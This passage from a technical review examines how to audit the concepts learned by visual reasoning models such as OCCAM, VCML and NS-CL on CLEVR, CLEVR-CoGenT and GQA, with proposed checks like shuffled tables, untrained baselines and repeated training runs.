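| New synonym, CLEVR | 68.7 | 80.2 | 94.1 |
| New synonym, GQA | 49.5 | 49.3 | 50.5 |
| Swapped colours, 200 extra images | 94.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| Swapped colours, 20 extra images | 79.7 | 95.7 | 95.1 |

OCCAM takes its reasoning cells from the MAC network. VCML could use a new synonym on CLEVR without ever having seen it with an image, but it performed at chance on GQA. Han and colleagues write that VCML also outperformed the other methods on GQA, by a smaller margin, but a one-point lead at chance level is not evidence that it could use the new words.

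The failure on GQA may have little to do with synonyms. In the same experiment, VCML answered 83.1% of its training questions correctly but only 52.3% of similar questions about new photographs. It had barely learned to recognise familiar words in new images, so it had little to transfer to a new word. On the same dataset, it scored 91.1% at judging unseen pairs of synonyms. Both results are possible if the model had largely memorised which training objects each word describes. Two synonyms would then get similar vectors from the training images, but neither vector would be much use for new photographs. This explanation is only a guess, because the two results come from separate experiments, but it is a reason to check how well a model recognises words in new images before trusting the relations it has learned between them.

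When the colours were swapped and there were only 20 extra images, VCML and NS-CL both did much better than MAC. NS-CL scored slightly higher than VCML, but the difference was smaller than the variation between VCML's runs. All three models scored nearly the same on scenes like those in training, with MAC at 99.1% and the other two at 99.7%.

The contribution of the text-only questions is less clear. In a further test, Han and colleagues varied the number of swapped images. VCML was ahead of the other models with more than three, but NS-CL had closed much of the gap by about ten. With many swapped images, VCML did about as well without the text-only questions. These questions also helped less with more image data in a task where the model has to find an object from a description such as "the red cube". With 1,000 questions about images, the text-only questions raised accuracy from 51.6% to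 59.7%. With 10,000, they raised it from 73.8% to 74.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

For rare bird species with five training images each, the text-only questions raised VCML's accuracy from 78.5% to 80.2% and MAC's from 60.4% to 70.8%. Relations between words seem to help most when the model has seen few examples or lacks a suitable structure, and much less when the images are already enough to learn what a word means.

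### One space per category

Zheng and colleagues re-examined NS-CL and found that its categories were less separate than its weights suggested. When they slightly changed only the colours in a scene, the model became much worse at judging material and shape.

To measure the effect, they made 4,000 images in which each colour was a neighbouring shade of the original. They asked about ten questions per image, none of which required recognising a colour. A model that kept colour separate from the other properties should have scored as well as before, but NS-CL's accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 98.9% on ordinary CLEVR questions. Counting accuracy fell the most, to 76.2%, probably because one misjudged object is enough to make a count wrong.

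Zheng and colleagues blame the way NS-CL combines its spaces. The formula for P(red) adds up comparisons from every category's space, so each concept can draw on all of them. Training also doesn't force the network for the material space to ignore colour, because using some colour information doesn't reduce accuracy in scenes where colours always take the same eight values.

Their alternative, visual superordinate abstraction, has two stages. In the first, the model trains like NS-CL on easy examples, with short programs and scenes of fewer than six objects. These examples include many questions that ask for a colour, shape, size or material. Zheng and colleagues report that after this stage, the model's weights assign each concept to the right category.

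In the second stage, the model commits to those assignments. Each concept belongs only to the category where it has the largest weight, and the model ignores the other spaces when it classifies an object. The probability of a concept m in category X becomes

P(m) = exp[(sₘ − γ) / τ] / Σₙ exp[(sₙ − γ) / τ],

where sₘ is the similarity between the object and the concept in the space for X, and n runs over the concepts in X. This is a softmax within one category. The probabilities of the eight colours add up to one, so "red" can only gain at the expense of the other colours.

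Two additions are meant to sharpen the categories further. The first keeps a running average of the objects the model has assigned to each concept, and lowers an object's score for a concept if it is far from that average. The second addresses correlations between properties in the training scenes. A small extra network learns to predict one property from another, such as shape from colour, and the model subtracts this prediction from its estimate when it classifies an object.

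The extra network is also useful to an auditor by itself. After training on the scenes with restricted colours, it gave a gray object a probability of about 2/3 of being a cube, 1/3 of being a sphere and almost none of being a cylinder. These shares are correct because spheres had all eight colours in those scenes, while cubes and cylinders had four each. The network found no connection between colour and material, which are unrelated in the data.

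The table shows the percentage of right answers as Zheng and colleagues added each part. "New combinations" means the model was trained only on scenes with restricted palettes, then tested on scenes with the palettes swapped.

| Model | New combinations | Altered colours |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 74.1 | 87.1 |
| One space per category | 77.7 | 92.9 |
| With both additions | 91.9 | 93.6 |

For altered colours, Zheng and colleagues report a relative gain of 7.5%, from 87.1% to 93.6%. Most of it comes from giving each category its own space. For new combinations, they report a relative gain of 15.6%, from MAC's 79.5%, the best earlier result in their comparison, to 91.9%. The separate spaces account for only 3.6 of the 17.8 points gained over NS-CL on new combinations. Averaging the objects adds 0.8 points, and subtracting the predicted shape adds 13.4.

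The categories alone are therefore a partial remedy. When a colour and a shape appear together in the training scenes, a model can put "cube" firmly in the shape category and still recognise cubes partly by their colour. Mao and colleagues reported 98.9% for NS-CL on new combinations, but they had pre-trained the category networks and kept them fixed, so that figure doesn't show that NS-CL could learn to separate the properties using only the restricted scenes.

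On ordinary CLEVR questions, the new model scored 99.1%, barely more than NS-CL. Zheng and colleagues didn't test it on photographs, which they name as a limitation. A softmax would cause difficulties there because it treats every object as having exactly one value in each category, which isn't true of zebras or mixed skies.

### Learned relations as audit evidence

The systems differ in what people tell them about the vocabulary:

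| System | Information about the vocabulary | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | Concept words, names of categories | A weight for each concept in each category |
| VCML | Concept words, statements about which words are synonyms or of the same kind | A yes/no answer for each pair of words |
| Visual superordinate abstraction | Same as NS-CL | One category for each concept |
| OCCAM with clustering | Lists of property words and relation words | Groups computed after training |

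Wang and colleagues present this as the main difference between their work and VCML, and say their method needs no external knowledge. It needs none for the relations between words, but someone still has to prepare the two lists.

The distinction matters more for an audit than for training. If the training questions state that "stone" and "concrete" aren't synonyms, VCML's answer about that pair mainly shows that it has learned the statement, which the developer already knew. The auditor wants to know whether the model applies the words to different surfaces, and the word-by-object table records that directly. VCML's judgements about unseen pairs, such as "kid" and "child", fall between these two kinds of evidence, because people taught it what "synonym" means but it had to infer from the images whether the relation holds.

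Built-in categories can also hide the errors an auditor is looking for. With one softmax per category, at most one colour can have a probability above 0.5, so a table with that cutoff would never record an object as both red and green, even if the model had learned nothing about what those colours look like. OCCAM's training does not force colours to be mutually exclusive, so if the clustering finds that they are, the result reflects how the model applies them.

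Teaching the relations has advantages when the goal is a better model. If every red object in the images is a cube, no analysis of the table can separate "red" from "cube", but teaching the model that "red" is a colour can settle what the word means. Teaching also works for rare words, whose co-occurrence scores are too noisy to use. It requires control over training, however, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it.

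If a model has learned relations between words, the auditor can compare them with how the model uses those words. For VCML, the auditor would use the model to classify a large set of objects, then build the word-by-object table from the results and compute θ for each pair of words. If VCML answered that "yellow" and "orange" aren't synonyms, but θ for their columns was 1.8, the model would have correctly learned that the words aren't synonyms while still applying them to nearly the same objects. If the answers and the table agree on pairs that the training questions never mentioned, the auditor has more reason to trust both.

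Neither approach would have revealed the colour experiment's finding that NS-CL's judgement of metal depended on colour. NS-CL classified about 99% of properties correctly on ordinary scenes, so a table built from those scenes would have given nearly perfect groups, and the model's category weights would have looked right too. To find the dependence, the auditor has to build the table twice, once from the original images and once from copies in which only the colours differ slightly, and check whether any entries for material, shape or size have changed.

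## Reading the groups as an audit

An auditor compares the groups with the ones a competent speaker would form and looks for an explanation wherever they differ. It helps to write down the expected groups beforehand, because almost any group of words can look sensible afterwards. The same difference can come from the model, the images or the clustering, so each finding calls for a further check:

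| Finding | What it may mean | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Two words merged that people keep apart, such as "yellow" and "orange" | The model can't tell them apart; the images rarely show one without the other; the annotators used both words for the same things | Show the model objects that only one of the words describes |
| Synonyms split, such as "cube" and "block" | The model learned one word poorly; one word has a bad cut; people use the words differently in questions | Swap the words in real questions and see whether the answers change |
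| A word in no group, such as "striped" | The vocabulary has no alternative to it; it describes everything; the model never learned it | Look at its base rate and its histogram of scores |
| A category that mixes properties, such as "cube" with "red" and "green" | The images lack some combinations; the model has learned a false link; the words are too rare to coincide | Rule out chance, then test the model on the missing combinations |
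| An expected category missing, such as colours that fall into several groups | The model confuses two of its members; some objects have two values; the word list is incomplete | Find the pairs without a link and look at the objects that have both words |

Swapping words distinguishes two causes of a split. If "block" and "cube" have different columns but the model gives the same answers with either word, the cut or the classifier probably caused the split. If the answers change, the model itself treats the words differently.

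A word without a group is often harmless. If CLEVR's questions used "metal" but never "rubber" or "matte", "metal" would belong to no super concept, even if the model recognised every metal object. The auditor can check that every object with a zero for "metal" is rubber.

### Scenes in which no cube is red

CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of scenes with restricted colours designed by Johnson and colleagues, shows how a category that mixes properties arises. In Condition A, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes. Spheres can be any colour in both conditions.

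Suppose an auditor receives a model trained on Condition A and has only images of that kind. If the three shapes are equally common, and each allowed colour is equally likely, a quarter of the cylinders and an eighth of the spheres are red. Red objects then make up 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 of the total, as in the standard scenes, and two thirds of them are cylinders. The scores for "red" with the three shapes are

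θ(cylinder, red) = 2/3 + 1/4 = 0.92

θ(sphere, red) = 1/3 + 1/8 = 0.46

θ(cube, red) = 0.

In the standard scenes, all three would be 0.46. "Cube" now excludes four colours and "cylinder" excludes the other four, so the fifteen concepts form 41 exclusive pairs instead of 33. The procedure still finds the four correct super concepts, but it also finds two false ones. One consists of "cube", "red", "green", "purple" and "cyan", the other of "cylinder", "gray", "blue", "brown" and "yellow".

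The false groups have lower coverage than the correct ones. The false group with "cube" includes all cubes, all cylinders (through their colours) and half of the spheres, so its coverage is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. The eight colours cover every object, so their coverage is 1. This difference exists only because spheres can have any colour. If spheres had the same palette as cylinders, every object would be either a cube or red, green, purple or cyan, and the false group would also have a coverage of 1.

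The false groups would also cause errors in the descriptions of objects. Algorithm 2 picks one concept from each super concept, even when none applies. Neither "cylinder" nor any of the four colours grouped with it applies to a red sphere, so the algorithm would give the sphere a false label. The same would happen to a gray sphere in the group with "cube", so every sphere would get a false label from one of the two groups.

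An auditor might remove the false groups automatically, for instance by dropping any group whose members all belong to other groups with full coverage. This would leave the four correct super concepts but delete the evidence that colour and shape are linked, so the auditor should record the eight unexpected exclusions first.

### Testing the missing combinations

The table from Condition A looks the same whether a model recognises every shape correctly or tells cubes from cylinders by their colour. To separate these cases, the auditor needs images with red cubes. Condition B includes some, and the auditor can make more with the code Johnson and colleagues published for rendering CLEVR's scenes. The most informative images come in pairs that are identical except that a cube is blue in one and red in the other. If the entry for "cube" changes between them, the colour must be the cause.

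The auditor should fill the new table from the model's raw attention scores, using the cuts from the original images. The classifier that Wang and colleagues use to fill gaps isn't suitable here because it would have been trained only on Condition A objects. It could therefore have learned the link between colour and shape even if the model had not.

If a red cube gets a one for both "red" and "cube", the exclusion was in the images but the model did not learn it. If it gets "red" and "cylinder", the model judges shape by colour. If it gets "cube" and "brown", the model judges colour by shape. If it gets no shape, that suggests the model has tied "cube" to the old colours without tying "red" to cylinders.

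Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, carried out much the same test on a network called TbD-net. It has a separate module for each property word, which marks the parts of the image that the word describes, so its output for "cube" resembles a column of the word-by-object table. They trained the network on Condition A and measured how often it identified a property correctly:

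| | Combinations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Guessing would give about 0.33 for shape, so the new colours seem to have pushed the network towards wrong answers. In one scene, the module for "cube" marked the gray and blue cubes, missed a cyan one and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The module for "brown" marked both a sphere and a cylinder, although TbD-net's training data contained no brown cylinders. The network had learned to recognise colour almost independently of shape, but its recognition of shape still depended on colour.

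Other models may differ. In the tests by Johnson and colleagues, the best model's accuracy fell by 34 points on colour questions about cubes and cylinders, but only from 90% to 81% on material questions about the same shapes. This suggests that the model still found most of the objects but got their colour wrong. The answers alone aren't enough to confirm this, because a model asked for the colour of the cube also has to recognise the cube.

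In *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, Shi, Zhang and Li (2018) gave their model the correct object labels instead of making it recognise the objects, and it answered questions about Condition B perfectly. Such errors therefore arose mostly in recognising the objects, the step that a word-by-object table records.

The shortcut is common in models that do well on the standard scenes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, reports that many models with nearly perfect accuracy on CLEVR did substantially worse between the two conditions. Mao and colleagues found that NS-CL learned to classify shapes by colour when they trained it directly on Condition A. Wang and colleagues didn't report testing OCCAM on these scenes, but the accuracy of the related MAC network fell from 96.9% to 79.5% in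 the comparison by Zheng and colleagues.

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), which tested another model on the two conditions, explains that a model that never sees a red cube can do well in training without learning that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape.

#### Reading individual entries

It isn't enough to run the clustering again on the new images and look at the groups. The next table gives calculated scores for Condition B, assuming that the model recognises all colours and all spheres and mistakes cubes only for cylinders and cylinders only for cubes:

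| Model | θ(cube, red) | θ(cylinder, red) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every shape | 0.92 | 0 |
| Gets 22% of cubes and cylinders right | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Judges these shapes entirely by colour | 0 | 0.92 |

The middle row uses TbD-net's figure for new combinations. Its score of 0.20 for "cube" and "red" is above 0.15, the boundary between exclusive and unrelated pairs on ideal CLEVR scores. The false exclusion would disappear from the groups, and the model would seem to pass even though it called 78% of the red cubes cylinders. The auditor should count how many red cubes have a one for "cube", and do the same for each of the other seven missing combinations. A hundred objects of each kind are enough to estimate the share to within about ten percentage points.

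#### Checking a repair

If the model has learned the false link, more training on the missing combinations can help. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* found that about 1,000 images with 10,000 questions from Condition B were enough for its model to learn the new combinations. After training on 3,000 such images, the model's accuracy on Condition B rose from 73.7% to 92.7%, but its accuracy on Condition A fell from 96.6% to 76.1%. The model may have replaced one link between colour and shape with the opposite one.

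TbD-net did better after the same amount of extra training, with 96.9% on Condition A and 96.3% on Condition B. The training only partly corrected the entanglement, though Mascharka and colleagues write that it was corrected. In their own measurements, the network's success at identifying shapes rose from 0.22 to 0.81 for the combinations from Condition B but fell from 0.90 to 0.77 for those from Condition A. After any repair, the auditor should fill in the table for both sets of combinations.

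### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can assign the wrong concepts to objects and still answer correctly. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by analysing the errors of a version of OCCAM that reasons only with the induced concepts. In the scene where the model recorded a brown cylinder and a red cube as each in front of the other, it miscounted the cubes behind the cylinder but correctly answered "red" when asked for the colour of the rubber cube.

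The question about colour doesn't depend on where the cube is, so the wrong relation had no effect. Wang and colleagues explain that a wrong concept may lead to a wrong answer when the question mentions that concept and the error concerns an object the model has to attend to. Otherwise the model can still answer correctly. A scene with six objects has 24 properties and 30 spatial relations (two for each pair), and CLEVR's ten or so questions per image check only some of them.

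Even a question that mentions the concept may not reveal the error, as with "behind the cylinder" in the question about the two brown cubes. Johnson and colleagues measured how much of each question matters by removing steps from its program and keeping the shortest version that still gave the right answer for the scene. They call this the effective question. Models made more errors as the effective question got longer, but the length of the full question made no clear difference.

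An auditor who wants to use the model's answers to test whether it knows a word can use the same method to choose questions that still contain the word in their effective form. If the effective question no longer contains "behind", a correct answer is no evidence that the model knows what "behind" means.

A similar problem can arise in systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which such a system predicts the right labels and follows its rules but attaches its concepts to the wrong things. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives the example of driving systems that confuse "pedestrian" with "red light". Both are reasons to stop, so the system still makes the right decision. The confusion becomes dangerous when the distinction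 matters, for example if a new rule allows an emergency vehicle to pass red lights.

More data doesn't necessarily help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that the shortcut can persist even when the training set includes every combination of red lights, green lights and pedestrians, because the correct and the faulty system make the same predictions on all of them. A word-by-object table could reveal the confusion. If the system applied both words to pedestrians and to red lights, the two words would have identical columns and the procedure would merge them.

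### What a word-based audit can't detect

#### Properties without a word

The table has columns only for words from the questions. Wang and colleagues assume that every concept has at least one such word, and look for these words among the nouns and adjectives in the training questions. But a model can also use properties that no question mentions.

Johnson and colleagues found signs of this with spatial relations. To answer a question about "a purple cube that is in front of the yellow metal sphere", a model can often just look for a purple cube in the front half of the image. On questions that ask for a property, their best model did significantly worse when they excluded the questions this shortcut could solve. No word in CLEVR means "in the front half of the image", so the audit has no column for it.

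The shortcut wouldn't disturb the groups either. Suppose a model judges an object to be in front of every other object if it is in the front half of the image, and behind every other object if it isn't. "Front" and "behind" would still exclude each other and cover every pair, so they would form a perfect super concept. But if objects are equally likely to be in either half, about half of all pairs would be contradictory, with each object in front of the other or each behind the other. The consistency check for relations would find these pairs. An auditor who already suspects that the model relies on a particular property could also add a column for it and compare that column with the model's, if the dataset records the property, as CLEVR does for positions.

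CLEVR's questions also use relations such as "the same size as", which Wang and colleagues didn't include in their list of relation words. They leave concepts expressed by phrases, and more complicated relations such as "a little bigger", for future work. Their groups for CLEVR can be completely correct without showing whether the model has learned what "same" means.

#### Words with exchanged meanings

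The co-occurrence scores depend only on how the columns relate to each other. If a model applied "red" to all green objects and "green" to all red ones, the groups would be the same. With CLEVR's equal base rates, all 8! × 3! × 2! × 2! = 967,680 ways to assign the words to the values within their categories give the same expected scores.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems with logical rules. When the rules divide the concepts into unconnected parts, concepts within one part can be swapped without breaking any rule. CLEVR's four super concepts are unconnected in this sense.

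If a model trained on CLEVR had mixed up its colours, the error would show when it answered "green" for the colour of a red cube. The danger is greater for systems whose answers don't name the concepts, such as one that decides whether to stop a car. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes giving systems that learn to recognise digits in this indirect way one labelled image of each digit. For an audit, this means checking a few objects in every column as well as the groups. The choice of objects matters because a model that took blue objects for cubes and red ones for cylinders would label a blue cube and a red cylinder correctly but mislabel a red cube.

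#### Dependence that leaves the groups intact

One property can also affect the model's judgement of another without changing any group. For example, NS-CL's recognition of metal depended on colour, but Zheng and colleagues saw this only when they altered the colours. A model might also judge size by how large an object looks in the image and call distant large objects "small". "Small" and "large" would still exclude each other and cover every object, so the groups would stay the same.

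Even frequent errors can leave the groups unchanged. Suppose a model's only error on the standard CLEVR scenes is to call some red cubes cylinders. If it misjudges 10% of red cubes, the score for "cube" and "red" falls from 0.46 to 0.41, which is still typical of unrelated words. It would have to misjudge about two thirds of them before the score reached 0.15 and the two words began to look exclusive. Comparing the share of red cubes that the model calls cubes with the share for blue cubes would reveal the problem much earlier.

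## Testing whether the groups reflect real structure

A model can make many errors without changing its groups, so correct groups are weaker evidence than they seem. They may also result from the images, which may allow only one sensible grouping, or from the clustering method, which may return groups for any input. Wang and colleagues test their groups in three ways. They compare the groups with CLEVR's own categories, make OCCAM answer questions using only the induced concepts, and compare OCCAM's word pairs on GQA with people's judgements.

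### The match with CLEVR's categories

On CLEVR, the groups exactly match the definitions in the generator program. Wang and colleagues inspected the groups themselves and reported 100% accuracy. The match is very unlikely to be luck, since fifteen concepts can be divided into groups in about 1.38 billion ways.

The images can explain the match, though. Because of how the generator assigns properties, clustering the generator's own record of the scenes, without any model, would produce the same groups. The match therefore shows that OCCAM learned to recognise the properties from questions and answers, but not that it represents colour as a category.

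The match doesn't require very accurate recognition either. Suppose again that each column misses 5% of its objects and wrongly includes 2% of the others. Two colours would then score about 0.07 instead of 0, which is still low enough to count as exclusive, and all the groups would be correct. To measure the table's accuracy, an auditor should compare each column with CLEVR's record and report both error rates for each word. Wang and colleagues don't report them.

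### Answering questions from the concepts alone

In the replacement test, Wang and colleagues gave OCCAM's reasoning module the induced concepts in place of visual features. On CLEVR, this replaces the 512 numbers for each object with 63 ones and zeros. Of these, 15 record the object's own properties and 48 record its four possible relations to each of up to twelve objects.

The reasoning module can't use these entries directly, so a new network, the projection module, converts them into lists of 512 numbers. Wang and colleagues first trained the projection module with the rest of OCCAM fixed, then trained the projection and reasoning modules together. The table compares the percentage of right answers from the resulting model and the original OCCAM, both using eight reasoning steps.

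| Questions | Visual features | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, all questions | 98.6 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR, counting | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| CLEVR, whether something exists | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| CLEVR, comparing numbers | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| CLEVR, asking for a property | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CLEVR, comparing properties | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| GQA, validation | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| GQA, test-dev | 55.6 | 54.2 |

Wang and colleagues put the accuracy loss at about 1% and conclude that the concepts are accurate and sufficient. The loss is small, but on CLEVR the error rate rises by half, from 1.4% to 2.1%. For questions that ask for a property, it rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. The likely cause is wrong entries in the concept lists, because if a cube is wrongly recorded as brown, the answer will usually be "brown".

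The CLEVR test has about 150,000 questions, so the overall difference is roughly 1,050 extra wrong answers, too many to be explained by the choice of questions. But Wang and colleagues report one figure for each model and no spread over repeated training runs, so the difference could partly reflect random variation in training.

Accuracy improved on questions that compare numbers, even though the concepts are computed from the visual features and can't contain more information than those features. The gain may come from the second round of training. It may also come from the projection module, whose five layers mix information from all the objects in the scene, which could help with counting. This mixing makes the reasoning steps harder to interpret, because the list that the reasoning module attends to for a cube may also contain information about the sphere next to it.

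#### Enough information is not the same as use

The test shows that the concepts contain enough information to answer the questions, but not that the original OCCAM used them, because the reasoning module had to be retrained before the comparison. On CLEVR, this result adds little to the first one. The question program computes every right answer from a description of the scene, so an accurate table of properties and relations must be sufficient.

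The test is also a weak check on how the words are grouped, because only groups that lose information would lower the score. If "cube" and "block" had separate entries, or each of the 96 combinations of properties had an arbitrary code number, the information would be the same and the retrained modules could learn to use it. But if "blue" and "cyan" were one concept, the model would have to guess between them for a quarter of the objects and would get about one in eight colour questions wrong.

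Researchers have found a similar problem with concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts from an image and then use only those concepts to classify it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model of this kind built on an already trained network can do well with meaningless concepts.

Suppose the network's features are a list a of d numbers, but they vary along only m independent directions. Then a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the matrix U converts it into features. The K "concepts" are random mixtures of the features:

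c = σ(Pa)

Here P is a random matrix with K rows, and σ is a function that can be reversed. If K is at least m, the final classifier can recover the features from the concepts:

a = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes the multiplication by PU. If 512 features varied along only 50 directions, 50 meaningless concepts would be enough to recover all 512. The classifier could then make the same predictions from the concepts as from the features. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that when a classifier is trained on concepts, its accuracy is a poor measure of whether those concepts have their intended meaning.

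*Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested random concepts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that ordinary concept bottlenecks were prone to this kind of leakage. A hierarchical design that limits which concepts the model can use at each step reached only 75% accuracy with the same number of random concepts. But guessing would give 10%, so even the more resistant design got a lot of information from meaningless concepts.

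The argument applies only partly to OCCAM on CLEVR, because rounding the concepts to ones and zeros irreversibly removes most of the detail in the visual features. On GQA, however, the vocabulary is much larger, and Wang and colleagues say they had to use soft values. Soft values for hundreds of words could preserve much of the original features, whatever the words mean, so the small loss on GQA is weaker evidence than the small loss on CLEVR.

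An auditor can check this by repeating the test with random concepts:

1. Replace each induced concept with a random mixture of the visual features.
2. On CLEVR, round each mixture to ones and zeros with a cut that gives the original concept's base rate. On GQA, keep soft values with a similar spread.
3. Train the projection and reasoning modules as before and compare the accuracy.

If random concepts reached 60% on GQA's validation questions, the meaning of the induced concepts would account for only about three points of the 63.1% accuracy. The auditor should also train a version that receives no concepts, because some questions can be answered from their wording. The accuracy after the first stage of training, when the reasoning module is still the original one, would also be useful. Wang and colleagues report none of these three results.

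### People's judgements on GQA

GQA has no complete record of the correct groups, so Wang and colleagues compared OCCAM's table with human judgement. For each of the 98 common words, the annotators picked two synonyms and two "uncorrelated" words, and ranked all four by similarity to the original word. The researchers classified a chosen word as uncorrelated if it described less than half of the original word's objects in OCCAM's table. For the GloVe embeddings, they used a tuned cutoff of 0.21.

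| | OCCAM's table | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on synonyms | 92.35% | 76.02% |
| Agreement on uncorrelated words | 63.78% | 60.71% |
| Agreement on both | 78.06% | 68.37% |
| Average ranking distance (lower is better) | 0.2585 | 0.3418 |

With two choices for each of 98 words, there are 196 choices for synonyms and 196 for uncorrelated words. The percentages for synonyms correspond to 181 correct choices for OCCAM and 149 for the embeddings, a clear lead for OCCAM. For uncorrelated words, the counts are 125 and 119, a difference too small to rule out chance.

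The result for uncorrelated words is worse than it looks from the percentage. Two exclusive words should describe almost none of the same objects, but the test accepts any share below half. OCCAM's table still failed for 71 of the 196 choices, where most of the objects that one word described also fit the other.

Wang and colleagues blame objects such as zebras, but these could explain a failure for "black" and "white" only if more than half of all black objects were also white. It seems more likely that the classifier applies common words too readily. It learns each word only from images whose questions contain that word, so it may get too few clear examples of objects that the word doesn't describe.

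These errors also affect the result for synonyms. If other non-synonyms exceeded the cutoff as often as the uncorrelated words did, each word would have about 34 false synonyms among the remaining 95. The full θ score would exclude some of them because it also uses the share in the other direction.

The ranking distance, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, doesn't require a cutoff. Each of the 98 rankings orders four words, which form six pairs, so there are 588 pairs in total. OCCAM's order differed from the annotators' on 152 pairs and the embeddings' order differed from the annotators' on 201, while random rankings would differ on about 294. This is better evidence that OCCAM's table contains information about similarity that the embeddings lack.

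The comparison still doesn't distinguish between what OCCAM learned from images and what it got from text. On GQA, Wang and colleagues initialized OCCAM's word embeddings with GloVe, so words with similar GloVe embeddings started as similar inputs to the network before any training on images.

Wang and colleagues also don't report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed. The published figures are all consistent with one set of choices and one ranking per word. Agreement matters because "uncorrelated" is ambiguous. The researchers use it to mean another concept from the same super concept, such as "white" for "black", but an annotator might reasonably choose "wooden". A second set of annotations would show how much the percentages depend on who made the choices.

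Finally, the study tests pairs of words on GQA, not complete groups. Wang and colleagues show correlations for only part of GQA's vocabulary, mostly as one-directional probabilities. They describe which words "can be grouped" but don't list the synonym sets and super concepts that the full procedure would produce. The evidence for complete groups comes from CLEVR alone.

### Whether others have repeated the results

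Wang and colleagues created a public repository for OCCAM's code in November 2020 and last updated it that December. In a directory listing stored in October 2025, the repository's description was still "Our code will be released soon". No replication seems to have been published, although one could be part of a project with a different name.

Anyone who rebuilds the method from the published description has to correct the reversed θ scale and decide how to handle overlapping groups. If the rebuilt version gave different groups, they would have trouble telling whether the original result was fragile or the reconstruction was wrong. An auditor with a working implementation can still run several tests that Wang and colleagues don't report.

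### Shuffled tables

Shuffling the table shows what the clustering returns when there are no relations to find. The auditor randomly shuffles the ones and zeros within each column, independently of the other columns. This preserves each word's base rate but removes any connection between words. The auditor then computes θ and forms groups as before, and repeats the whole procedure, including the shuffle, about 1,000 times.

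With ideal CLEVR columns, the shuffled scores would run from 0.25 for two colours to 1.00 for two words for size or material. The mixture model would still fit three curves. The lowest would probably cover the colour pairs, and perhaps the colour-shape pairs, while the highest might cover the scores of 1.00. The procedure could then label colours as mutually exclusive and "small" and "large" as synonyms, based only on how common the words are.

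The auditor should therefore compare the scores as well as the groups. "Red" and "green" score 0 in the real table and 0.25 in the shuffled ones, while "cube" and "block" score 2 and 0.67, respectively. With hundreds of thousands of objects, shuffling would almost never produce the real scores.

For photographs, the auditor should also shuffle each column within types of objects, for example among roofs and among beaches separately. This preserves how often each word describes each type. "Pointy" and "sandy" would rarely describe the same object even after this shuffle, so their low score wouldn't be evidence that they belong to one category. "Open" and "closed" would often describe the same door after the shuffle, so their score in the real table would be noticeably lower than in the shuffled one.

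A group that passes reflects a real pattern in the table, but that pattern could still come from the images. The auditor needs other tests to find out whether it does.

### Untrained models

To measure what question training contributed, the auditor can run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy should keep any parts that the developers took from elsewhere. OCCAM on CLEVR starts with an image network trained on ImageNet, and OCCAM on GQA starts with GloVe embeddings and uses object features from an existing detector. If the auditor randomised these parts too, they would mistake the parts' contribution for an effect of question training.

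On GQA, an untrained model might also group synonyms correctly. If "kid" and "child" have nearly the same embedding, even a random network will give them nearly the same score for every object, so they'll form a synonym set. Only the improvement from the untrained model to the trained one is evidence that the model learned their relation from questions and images. If the untrained model already agreed with annotators on 85% of synonyms, for instance, the trained model's 92.35% would be much weaker evidence of learning.

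Wang and colleagues don't mention using pretrained word embeddings for CLEVR. If the embeddings start at random, "cube" and "block" should have unrelated columns before training. If the procedure still grouped the two words in an untrained model, that would reveal an error in the procedure, such as a classifier mistakenly trained on the generator's labels.

As a related check, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names in several bottleneck models with random phrases such as "bird pizza". One of the models could still predict correctly from just one or two of these phrases. This happened because its labels were made by assigning each concept to particular classes, so a concept's label revealed the class whatever its name meant.

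OCCAM's labels have a similar weakness, since Algorithm 1 labels objects for a word only in images whose questions contain it. The auditor can add a few random embeddings to the word list, attach each one to the questions that contain a real word, and create columns for them. The random embeddings should have single-peaked scores and shouldn't join any synonym set. If a random embedding attached to the questions that contain "leafy" gets nearly the same column as "leafy", the column reflects the choice of images more than the meaning of the word.

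### Several training runs

Retraining a model with a different random seed changes its starting weights and the order of its examples. The new model may have nearly the same accuracy but apply its words differently. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports something similar for a model whose concepts came from the language model GPT-3. Asking GPT-3 again produced 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. The accuracy hardly changed, at 71.89% compared with 71.95%, but the concepts and weights in the explanations could be quite different.

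The auditor can compare the synonym sets from two runs by checking every pair of words. The runs agree on a pair if both put the two words together or both keep them apart. But most pairs are not synonyms, so the share of pairs they agree on is misleadingly high. On CLEVR, a run that found no synonyms would agree with the correct sets on 332 of 351 pairs, or 95%.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

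ARI = (both − expected) / (average − expected)

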